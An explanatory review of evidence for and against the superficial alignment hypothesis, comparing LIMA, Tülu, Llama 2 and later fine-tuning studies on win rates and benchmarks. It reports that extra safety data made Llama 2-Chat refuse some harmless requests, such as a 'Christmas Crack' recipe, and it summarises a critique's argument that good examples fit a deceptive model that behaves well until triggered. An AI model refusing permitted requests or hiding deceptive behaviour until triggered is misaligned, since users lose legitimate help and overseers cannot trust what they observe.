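# Critiques of and Counterevidence to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

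## The hypothesis and the 300-prompt test behind it

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that the language model behind an AI chatbot gains almost all of its knowledge and skill in the first and largest stage of training, and that the later stages mainly teach it a style of answering. Researchers at Meta AI and three universities proposed it in May 2023. Whether it is true affects how much money is worth spending on the later stages, which can involve millions of interactions with human annotators, and how much anyone should expect those stages to change a model.

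In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but often fails to answer questions. Post-training is all the training that follows. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. When the prompts are instructions, this is usually called instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes more work, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

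Researchers measure the results in two ways. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a human or model judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions scored against known answers or by automatic checks. GSM8K, a benchmark that recurs in this debate, is a collection of grade-school maths word problems with about 7,500 training examples. Each problem takes several steps of arithmetic, and the final number is either right or wrong.

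### The claim

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LIMA* that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that follows, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model has absorbed many kinds of text, from forum quarrels to encyclopaedia entries, and alignment picks out the part that looks like a helpful assistant replying. They inferred that if alignment is largely a matter of style, one could "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model with "a rather small set of examples".

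The experiment tests the corollary, not the hypothesis directly. Failure with a small set of examples would cast doubt on the hypothesis, but success would also be consistent with rival hypotheses. A thousand examples might be enough to produce pleasant answers even if a million examples, or a long course of reinforcement learning, would have taught the model something new.

The paper also doesn't define "capabilities" or "sufficiently". "Sufficiently" could mean well enough that people like the answers in a chat, or well enough to match the best achievable score on a task such as GSM8K. These are separate claims, and neither is the same as saying that later training adds no ability. Much of the dispute over LIMA comes from people treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

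### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without RLHF. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform tone.

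The team gathered 300 new prompts for the test. Its members wrote 230, and the other 70 were question titles from the Reddit forum AskReddit. The finished model, also called LIMA, and five other models each answered every prompt once. The other models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its older DaVinci003, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, and a version of LLaMA 65B that the team had fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of a dataset called Alpaca. Crowd workers saw a prompt with two answers and marked one as significantly better, or neither. GPT-4 also judged the answers in the same way. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, and the workers agreed with one another 82% of the time.

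LIMA's answers were equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that this "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

The team also ran a smaller test of multi-turn conversation. The 1,000 training examples contained no conversations of more than one turn, and in 6 of 10 live chats the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After the team added 30 sample dialogues and retrained the model, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are very few for learning conversation from scratch, so it is reasonable to think that the base model already had most of what it needed. However, the test covered only ten chats, and the team graded them itself.

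A test of data quantity is more important for the later disputes. The team fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers that grew up to 16-fold. The model answered each test prompt five times, and ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The grades levelled off as the samples grew. But filtering the training answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point, and training on varied Stack Exchange prompts earned higher grades than training on wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions.

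The meaning of that plateau depends on the grading scale. The instructions to ChatGPT describe a 4 as a clear, complete and detailed answer. Raising a 4 to a 6 depends on extra insight and, to a large extent, on organisation, and the instructions list headings, bullet points and numbered lists as merits. None of the six descriptions mentions whether the answer is correct, so a model that became more accurate but no better organised could easily have produced the same plateau.

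### Ties, prompts and missing benchmarks

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a harsh early critique, appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Its author is very probably Cleo Nardo, who raises the same objection to the 43% figure in a comment collected in *All of Cleo Nardo's Comments + Replies*, that people care about things like passing a law exam.

The post points out that LIMA's headline figures add ties to wins. The table separates them, using shares the post's author took from the paper's chart.

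| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |

When crowd workers clearly preferred one model's answer, they chose GPT-4's about three times as often as LIMA's. The word "equivalent" in the paper's abstract is also generous, because a judge who slightly preferred one answer had to mark "neither".

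The last column is the estimate in *MetaAI* of the result if judges had been forced to choose. It assumes that their preferences follow a bell curve and that they call a tie within a band around indifference. For GPT-4, the edges of that band fall at 18% and 43% of the curve, or 0.92 and 0.18 standard deviations below the middle. The midpoint between those edges is 0.55 standard deviations below the middle, and 29% of the curve lies below that point.

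The results are also subject to sampling error. The standard error of a share p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 43% of 300 prompts, this gives √(0.43 × 0.57 / 300), or about 0.029. A 95% interval extends roughly twice that far, just under 6 points either way, so the true figure could lie between about 37% and 49%. This uncertainty matters little for the comparison with GPT-4, but more for the comparison with DaVinci003, which Zhou and colleagues found striking because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. LIMA led DaVinci003 by 9 points (44% to 35%), and the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points, assuming one judgement per prompt.

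This calculation treats the 300 prompts as a random draw from what users ask, which they were not. The same team wrote 230 of them and a fifth of the training examples. It split its members into two groups to keep the sets apart, but acknowledged in a footnote "significant contact between the groups before the annotation process" and shared habits visible in the data. Sampling formulas don't account for this kind of bias. Of 50 test prompts that the team examined closely, 43 had a training example with a somewhat related format. The model failed on 6 of the 50, and on 4 of 20 prompts that had no such training example. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that LIMA generalises well, but with only 20 prompts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

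The paper doesn't break down the 300 prompts by type, so it's unclear how many call for maths, code or several steps of reasoning, where style matters least. The examples it prints include parenting advice, a recipe, a stand-up routine and a pizza order, and the AskReddit titles were questions for general discussion. GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA*, the public release of the data, includes all 300 test prompts, so anyone can do the count.

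The critique in *MetaAI* focuses most on the lack of benchmarks. Its author checked the paper's whole bibliography before believing that the team had not run MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) or any similar test. This gap is serious because the hypothesis concerns knowledge and capabilities, while the experiment measured which of two answers a crowd worker preferred. A crowd worker can see at once whether an answer is well laid out, but it is harder to tell whether the code in it runs.

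The evidence on safety is even thinner. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a harmful request, and the team tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts. It answered 80% of them safely, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Nobody gave the same prompts to Claude, GPT-4 or any other rival, so the result has no baseline. The post's author adds that developers often use RLHF to make harmful answers rarer, and that a test of average preference would barely reflect this improvement. A chatbot that abused one user in ten could still win such a test if its answers were otherwise slightly better than its rival's.

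### What the replies got right

Several readers thought the post went too far. One argued that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, since nobody knows how much of a benchmark score comes from badly built questions or from test questions that leaked into the training data. That is a fair reason to use human judges, but a weaker reason to use only human judges.

Another reader pointed out that MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, measure capability, and that alignment training is very unlikely to raise scores on them. The post's author agreed that neither is an alignment benchmark. But capability benchmarks are the right way to test this hypothesis, because it also predicts that post-training will leave MMLU scores flat.

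Another argument was that GPT-4 was the best model available at the time, so competing with it at all was impressive, and it was a much harder standard than a model trained with the same computing power. This seems right, and it exposes a problem with the design. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 all differ from LIMA in their base models as well as in their post-training, so neither a loss to GPT-4 nor a win over DaVinci003 is strong evidence about the hypothesis. Only the Alpaca model shares LIMA's base, and there 1,000 examples did beat 52,000. But an older OpenAI model had generated the Alpaca answers, with no careful screening, so the comparison mostly shows that good examples beat a much larger number of mediocre ones. The test lacks a more informative comparison, between LIMA and the same LLaMA 65B after RLHF or after training on far more data of equal quality.

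*MetaAI* ends by arguing on theoretical grounds that a small set of well-behaved examples cannot make a model safe, because every example is also consistent with a deceptive character who behaves well until triggered. Its author labels this argument as personal opinion. A reader called it a non sequitur, because eliminating bad answers was never part of the hypothesis. The author then appealed to the corollary, arguing that if it is false, so is the hypothesis. But the author conceded that "sufficiently" in the corollary might mean as little as giving safe answers 80% of the time, a standard LIMA meets.

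### Wider tests of the same data

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran the benchmarks that the original paper lacked. They fine-tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, either on LIMA's data or on instruction sets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples. Across 34 benchmarks, the LIMA-tuned models did better than their base models but worse than the models tuned on the larger sets. The smaller LIMA-tuned model fell behind on world knowledge, symbolic problem solving and reading comprehension. When GPT-4 judged answers to LIMA's 300 prompts, however, it preferred the LIMA-tuned models to those tuned on the larger sets, choosing the 30B version 60.7% of the time. Those prompts suit LIMA's data by design, although GPT-4 also preferred the LIMA-tuned models on prompts drawn from the rival dataset.

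Which training set did better therefore depended on how the models were evaluated, much as feared in the LessWrong critique. The difference came from how closely the training examples resembled the test, not from the size of the dataset. A random 1,000 examples from the larger set were enough for MPT-30B to match the full 56,200 on the benchmarks, and MPT-7B needed 5,000. This supports the corollary, at least at the level of skill these models had, but counts against the idea that one good set of 1,000 examples serves every purpose. Jha and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between scores may be noise.

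Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, expanded the chat test to 1,030 prompts from five collections, with Llama-2-7B as the base model. As a simple alternative to LIMA's hand-picked data, they used the 1,000 longest answers in the Alpaca dataset. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the LIMA-tuned one by 46.3% to 28.3%. Model judges tend to favor longer answers, but the two models wrote answers of similar length.

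The team then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite those 1,000 answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, a model trained on the rewritten answers won 6.0% of the time, while one trained on LIMA's data won 2.7%. Meta's chat version of the same base model, which was trained on 27,000 instructions and 3 million preference pairs, won 5.0%. A thousand examples from a source other than LIMA can evidently improve chat quality a lot.

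Zhao and colleagues also ran benchmarks. Across four of them, the base model averaged 53.1%, the model fine-tuned on LIMA's data averaged 55.9%, and the model fine-tuned on the rewritten answers averaged 56.4%. Because every model had the same pretraining, the researchers attributed the differences to how well fine-tuning had taught each one to follow the steps of a task. They excluded HellaSwag because some of its examples also appear in LIMA's training set, the kind of leak the LessWrong reader had worried about. They also excluded GSM8K because none of the models did well enough on it for a meaningful comparison.

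Pengfei Liu, who co-wrote *LIMA*, later helped extend its small-data claim to mathematics in *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *LIMO* fine-tuned a model on 817 maths problems and reported scores of 57.1% on AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American contest for strong secondary-school students, and 94.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A pleasant style does not raise the score on either test, so *LIMO*'s claim is a far more demanding version of the corollary than *LIMA*'s 300 prompts could check.

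## More data and human feedback: the Tülu and Llama 2 studies

In June 2023, a month after LIMA, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the kind of broad test LIMA lacked. They fine-tuned base models of 6.7 to 65 billion parameters on 12 public instruction datasets and scored them on benchmarks as well as on chat preference. In July, Meta's report on Llama 2 described a far larger investment in human feedback. The models in both studies are long obsolete, but the comparisons still matter because they include models that share a base and differ in post-training. LIMA's comparison with GPT-4 and the other commercial chatbots mostly lacked this control.

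### Twelve datasets, one base model

Wang and colleagues' most useful results come from training LLaMA 13B separately on each dataset. They measured preference with the original AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of DaVinci003. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows selected results in per cent, with answer lengths in tokens.

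| Training data | Examples | Average answer length in the data | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 100,000 | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 | 100,000 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 3.2 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 21.9 |
| Open Assistant | 34,795 | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 58.1 |
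| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 70.5 |
| Tülu mixture | about 490,000 | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 56.5 |

Chain-of-thought data consists of questions with the reasoning written out before the answer. Training on it raised the model's score from 29 to 80 correct answers on 200 sampled GSM8K maths problems, but the model won only 6% of its chat comparisons. Training on Open Assistant, a collection of crowdsourced conversations, produced a model that won 58.1% of its chat comparisons but solved only one more maths problem than the base model. Someone who ran only a chat test would strongly prefer the Open Assistant model, without learning that the chain-of-thought model solved more than twice as many of the maths problems.

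This is a serious problem for LIMA's chat-only test, but a smaller one for the hypothesis. A model can win chat comparisons without gaining ability, which is roughly what we would expect if chat training teaches style.

Wang and colleagues then found that, across the 13B models, win rate under GPT-4's judgments had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. They also built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more unique tokens, and its win rates accounted for 91% of the variance in GPT-4's. They did not conclude that GPT-4 merely counts tokens, and the correlation doesn't show that it does. Length and quality rise together in these datasets, and nobody varied one while holding the other fixed. ShareGPT, for example, consists of users' conversations with chatbots, so its answers are long but may also be better than the one-line answers in Flan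 V2.

Some evidence suggests that the judge missed real differences, though. GPT-4 gave a 7B Tülu model a higher win rate (48.6%) than it gave a 65B model trained only on human-written data (43.4%). But when 18 researchers and students rated answers individually, they found more of the 65B model's answers acceptable.

### Where the maths gain came from

The 25-point rise on GSM8K is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can teach a skill than it looks, because the training data included GSM8K's own training set. Wang and colleagues took their chain-of-thought examples from a Google collection described in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023). A follow-up study, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), states that these examples include the GSM8K training set. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) also treats GSM8K as a task on which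 Flan-style models have trained.

This isn't cheating, because the test problems differ from the training problems. But the gain came from training on the task itself, with worked solutions, and not from general instruction tuning. Longpre and colleagues found a similar link between training data and test scores in a 3-billion-parameter model. When they left chain-of-thought data out of the training mixture, the average score on reasoning tests fell from 41.4 to 29.1, while the MMLU score fell by only half a point.

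It is unclear whether the 13B model learned to reason better or to use reasoning it already had. The base model had eight worked examples in its prompt, so the gain doesn't come just from seeing the right format once or twice. But most of the gain disappears when the model has to answer without writing out its steps, with the score rising only from 7.0 to 12.5. Either learning better steps or practice in laying out steps reliably would produce this pattern.

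Results from another dataset in the study show how much format alone can matter. SuperNI consists of existing language tasks converted into instructions, with answers averaging 39 tokens. A 7B model trained on it scored 37.4 on BBH when it answered directly, better than its base model, but 3.3 when it had to reason step by step. The model could evidently still do many of the tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on data without written-out reasoning makes a model forget how to produce it. The 34-point gap between answer formats helps the hypothesis's defenders because it is a good reason not to read every benchmark change as a change in underlying ability.

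### Smaller gains for stronger models

The evidence most favourable to the hypothesis comes from the largest model. On LLaMA 65B, the Tülu mixture raised MMLU from 58.7 to 59.2 and lowered BBH from 58.1 to 54.4, whereas on the 7B model it raised them by 13.3 and 5.5 points respectively. Wang and colleagues concluded that this kind of training does not improve abilities that are already strong in the base model.

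The case is stronger for knowledge. In their appendix, the untuned 65B model scored 63.3 on MMLU with five example questions in the prompt, while the three tuned 65B models scored between 60.8 and 62.8. On this test, five examples in the prompt helped the model at least as much as training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

Maths fits the conclusion about strong capabilities less well. Even at 65B, the Tülu mixture raised the GSM8K score from 50.0 to 59.0, although with 200 problems a 9-point difference is close to the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues later fine-tuned Llama 2 70B and raised its GSM8K score from 55.5 to 73.0, while its MMLU score rose by less than 3 points. So the conclusion holds up well for factual knowledge, but it is too broad if it covers a task whose practice problems are in the training data.

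These results don't show how many examples a model needs. Wang and colleagues did not systematically vary the size of any dataset, and their 12 datasets differ in source, content and answer length as well as size. We therefore can't tell from the study whether 1,000 chain-of-thought examples would have raised GSM8K scores as much as 100,000 did. They also didn't test LIMA's data.

The follow-up study trained a suite of models called Tülu 2 on a new mixture, which cut the chain-of-thought sample from 100,000 examples to 50,000. GSM8K scores fell at every model size, from 53.0 to 46.0 for the 13B model. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, but much else in the mixture changed at the same time, so the result only hints at the effect of sample size. The new mixture also added 1,030 examples from LIMA, but these made up 0.3% of the total, far too little to reveal their effect.

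### Preference training in Tülu 2

The Tülu 2 study also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For the 70B model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6% to 95.1% and made answers about 40% longer. The MMLU score rose by half a point, and the GSM8K score fell by 1.5 points. Ivison and colleagues took this as a sign that DPO doesn't significantly change what a model can do. They noted one exception in a test of question answering in 11 languages, where the score fell from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because the preference data was mostly English.

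That is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts for this kind of training. But the preference data mostly concerned general helpfulness, so the result may not extend to post-training aimed at particular skills. The later recipe in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) also included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

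In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found that replacing millions of third-party examples with a smaller, cleaner set notably improved their results, a finding they called "similar in spirit" to LIMA's. They stopped collecting SFT data at 27,540 examples. When they compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's own, the model's were often just as good, so they moved their annotation budget to collecting human preferences.

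Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model and chose the better one. The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then used them to produce five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

The first four versions relied on rejection sampling. The current model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the team fine-tunes the model on the answer with the highest score. For the last version they added proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the model continually as it generates answers. PPO maximises the quantity

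reward = reward model's score − β × D

where D measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps training stable and makes it harder for the model to find odd answers that score well but that people dislike.

### The gains over supervised fine-tuning

Touvron and colleagues measured each version of Llama 2-Chat by its win rate against ChatGPT. When their own reward models did the scoring, the model passed 50% on both helpfulness and safety only after RLHF-V3. Those reward models had also selected the model's training answers, so their scores were likely biased in its favor. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the advantage was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

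Human raters were less impressed with the 70B model. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters for each, it won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. The prompts covered factual questions, writing, language help, recommendations and dialogue, but not coding or reasoning. The published human comparison also didn't include an SFT-only version of Llama 2, so it shows how good the finished model was but not how much RLHF contributed.

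Ivison and colleagues ran the missing benchmarks. The percentages below compare their results for the base models with those for Llama 2-Chat and Tülu 2.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 52.0 | 25.0 | 48.9 | – |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 53.2 | 9.0 | 40.3 | 91.4 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 55.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 78.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 64.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 | – |
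| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 60.9 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 94.5 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 67.3 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 86.6 |

After training on more than a million human comparisons, Llama 2-Chat excelled in chat evaluations but was mostly no better than its base model on these tests. Tülu 2, which had plenty of task data but no preference training, shows the opposite pattern. Some of Llama 2-Chat's low scores may reflect how the tests extract answers. On GSM8K, the scorer takes the last number in the response, which would penalise a model that adds a closing remark containing a number. This penalty could hide a real gain, so although the table shows little improvement from this round of human feedback, it is weaker evidence that the model's abilities didn't improve.

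### Did human feedback take the model beyond its examples?

Touvron and colleagues believed that RLHF had done something SFT could not. They argued that human annotators vary in skill, so a model trained to imitate them learns their bad answers along with their good ones, and that its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". Comparing two answers is easier than writing one, just as people who can't paint can still judge a painting, so feedback can reward answers that no annotator would have written. As evidence, they showed that the model's reward scores shifted upward from one version to the next, with the worst answers gradually disappearing. They suggested that RLHF fundamentally drives the superior writing abilities of language models.

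The first part of this argument is convincing, but the last step doesn't follow, at least as an objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and much of that text presumably came from better writers than Meta's annotators. The model can write better than the people who produced its 27,540 fine-tuning examples by drawing on what it learned in pretraining.

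Rejection sampling trains the model on the best of its own answers. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer to some prompt 5% of the time. In 20 attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of giving at least one. If the reward model scores that answer highest, fine-tuning can make such answers the usual response. That is a large practical improvement, but the model already had the ability in some form. The gain over SFT is therefore evidence mainly against the idea that a few examples are enough, and much weaker evidence against the claim that abilities come from pretraining.

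Two things complicate this argument. First, after several rounds, the model may give answers that the original would almost never have produced, which makes it hard to say whether training revealed an existing ability or created a new one. Second, Meta ran rejection sampling only with the 70B model, then trained the smaller models on its answers. The argument about a model's own best answers doesn't apply to those smaller models, because they learned from a larger model's answers.

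Even the evidence against small datasets is indirect, because the Llama 2 study's SFT baseline had 27 times as many examples as LIMA, and the study didn't test a 1,000-example version. It would be surprising if 1,000 of the same annotations had produced a better model than all 27,540. But Zhao and colleagues' model trained on 1,000 rewritten answers did beat the 7B Llama 2-Chat, so well-chosen examples can sometimes make up for a great deal of human feedback in chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote those answers, however, and may have passed on some of the benefit of OpenAI's own post-training.

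Parts of the Llama 2 report support the hypothesis. Touvron and colleagues used 1,000 examples to teach the model about dates, such as how long ago an event happened, and found in dozens of manual tests that it could then organise its knowledge by time. They inferred that next-token prediction had already taught it much of the concept of time. They also observed the model calling a sequence of external tools that nobody had trained it to use.

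### More safety data

The report's most direct test of data quantity concerns safety. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model, using from 0% to 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As safety data increased, average safety scores rose substantially and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed level. The version trained on 1% of the safety data used about 1,000 safety examples, about as many as LIMA's entire fine-tuning set.

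A few thousand demonstrations were enough for the model to start writing detailed, safe responses, often better than the average annotator's. The additional data helped with rare and adversarial prompts, the sort of improvement that an average-preference test would miss, according to the LessWrong critique of LIMA. It also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as one for a recipe called "Christmas Crack". Such refusals remained very rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%.

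The safety scores come from Meta's own reward models, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, an improvement is plausible, and it is evidence against the idea that 1,000 examples are enough for reliable behaviour. It is only weak evidence that the training added new abilities, because a model may already be able to recognise a harmful request and still need many examples to refuse it consistently.

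## Whether task performance keeps rising with more fine-tuning examples

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured how maths and coding scores change as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, which neither the Tülu nor the Llama 2 study did. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the experiments are simple and other teams have run similar ones.

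They attribute three claims to the hypothesis:

- A model learns its knowledge entirely during pretraining.
- Post-training is largely about style and doesn't teach new capabilities.
- A small number of examples can saturate performance on a task, meaning that further examples no longer raise the score.

This wording is stronger than LIMA's, which uses "almost entirely" rather than "entirely" and "sufficiently tune" rather than "saturate". A model that learns one new fact in fine-tuning disproves "entirely" but not "almost entirely". Likewise, a maths score that keeps rising after 1,000 examples disproves saturation, but not LIMA's vaguer "sufficiently". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which offers a more precise definition, argues that critics have exploited such undefined terms. The saturation claim has some basis in LIMA, though, where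 helpfulness grades levelled off with more data.

### A power law in the number of examples

The team fine-tuned separate copies of base models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier where the training set ran out. The main results come from Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but the team also tested Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. For maths, they trained and tested on GSM8K. Their multihop questions require a model to chain two facts, such as which actress played a film role and which government post she later held. They also tested coding and instruction following, where a program can check, for instance, whether an answer exceeds 400 words.

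They fitted the results to the formula

P = aD^(1/b)

where P is accuracy in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The larger b is, the less extra data helps. For Llama-3-8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the predicted accuracy at 1,000 examples is 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66), or about 48%. The same calculation gives 36% at 100 examples and 62% at the full 7,500. Ten times the data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The table applies the published constants for Llama-3-8B to each task.

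| Task and training data | b | Predicted at 100 examples | Predicted at 1,000 examples | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 36% | 48% | × 1.35 |
| Multihop questions (SubQA) | 7.77 | 21% | 28% | × 1.34 |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 11.90 | 46% | 56% | × 1.21 |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 21.12 | 38% | 43% | × 1.12 |
| Coding (StarCoder Self-Align) | 23.43 | 33% | 36% | × 1.10 |

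Maths performance clearly keeps rising after 100 examples. Coding performance is much closer to levelling off by then, since going from 100 to 10,000 examples raises the predicted score by only 7 points. The choice of examples also matters a lot. By these fits, it would take almost 4,000 Dolly examples to match 100 from Conifer, whose prompts contain the kind of explicit constraints that the test checks.

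The data are too limited to establish a power law. The maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it must flatten at some point, and each curve is based on only about five dataset sizes. Between 100 and 7,500 examples, a logarithmic curve with the same endpoints stays within 2 points of the power law, while sampling error on a GSM8K score in this range is nearly 3 points either way. The difference matters when deciding how much data to collect, because each tenfold increase adds more points than the last under a power law but the same number under a logarithmic curve. It matters much less for the hypothesis, since the score keeps rising in both cases.

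A bigger worry is that the team made three passes over the data at every size, so the model with 7,500 examples got 75 times as much training as the model with 100. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that a Llama 3 model scored higher on maths benchmarks after more passes over fewer distinct examples, or with a higher learning rate. Some of the gain in the curves may therefore come from extra training rather than extra examples.

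### How much a good prompt achieves

The team tested every model without worked examples in the prompt, which may understate what the base models could do. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues gave the same Llama-3-8B base model five solved GSM8K problems in the prompt, and it scored 50.2%. With eight solved problems from outside GSM8K, it scored 54.7%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 57.2% for a slightly later release.

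In Raghavendra and colleagues' study, a model trained on 1,000 GSM8K examples scored 46.5%, no better than prompting with a handful of examples. Much of the early improvement probably comes from the model learning what sort of answer to give. After training on the full 7,500 examples, the model beat all three prompted scores, but by only 5 to 12 points.

Raghavendra and colleagues argue that larger models learn better from additional data, and their fits imply a bigger rise for Llama-3-70B between 100 and 7,500 examples (about 32 points, against 28 for the 8B model). But the 70B fit reaches only about 86% at 7,500 examples, and the base model scores 82% to 84% with worked examples in its prompt. Measured from that prompted score, fine-tuning had less left to add to the larger model.

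An earlier study, *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), made the comparison under more uniform conditions. It tested fine-tuning on all of GSM8K against putting eight solved problems in the prompt. Fine-tuning did better in every case, raising the score from 11.0% to 35.9% for LLaMA 7B and from 35.6% to 54.6% for LLaMA 33B. Gains this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that a few examples suffice for top performance. But, as in the Tülu study, stronger base models benefited less, which fits the hypothesis better. They gained less from each doubling of the data and needed more data before fine-tuning beat prompting.

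Yuan and colleagues also got 41.6% from Llama-2-7B, about twice the 21% to 22% that Raghavendra and colleagues' fits imply for the same model and training set. Part of the gap might arise because Raghavendra and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and penalised repeated tokens, which is awkward in arithmetic, where the same numbers keep coming up. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the scores on any one curve.

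### Style and reasoning

The team also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with copies trained on 1,000 examples of each task. GPT-4o judged which answers were better, using LIMA's judging prompt.

| Test | Accuracy after LIMA data | Accuracy after task data | Judge preferred LIMA-tuned model | Judge preferred task-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
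| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, GPT-4o almost never preferred the model that was right three times as often. This failure is far more extreme than the judge bias in the Tülu study, and is probably related to the GSM8K format, a terse list of sub-questions that looks nothing like a chatbot's answer. On multihop questions GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model, so preference judging doesn't always fail on reasoning tasks.

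A base model that can solve half of GSM8K with a good prompt solved only 15% after training on LIMA's data. This is a bigger problem for win rates than for the hypothesis, because the model already had the ability and LIMA's examples didn't bring it out.

To find out what improves with more data, the team collected wrong answers from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o checked each answer for formatting and reasoning errors and, in maths, for arithmetic errors. Formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off at about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. This is the study's best evidence that the later gains aren't just from better formatting.

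The correlations that Raghavendra and colleagues cite in support are less convincing. For Llama-3-8B, total maths errors track reasoning errors with an r² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), but also formatting errors with an r² of 0.93. High correlations are almost guaranteed when there are only four stages of training and both kinds of error are falling. A wrong answer also nearly always contains a wrong step, so reasoning errors are bound to follow the total.

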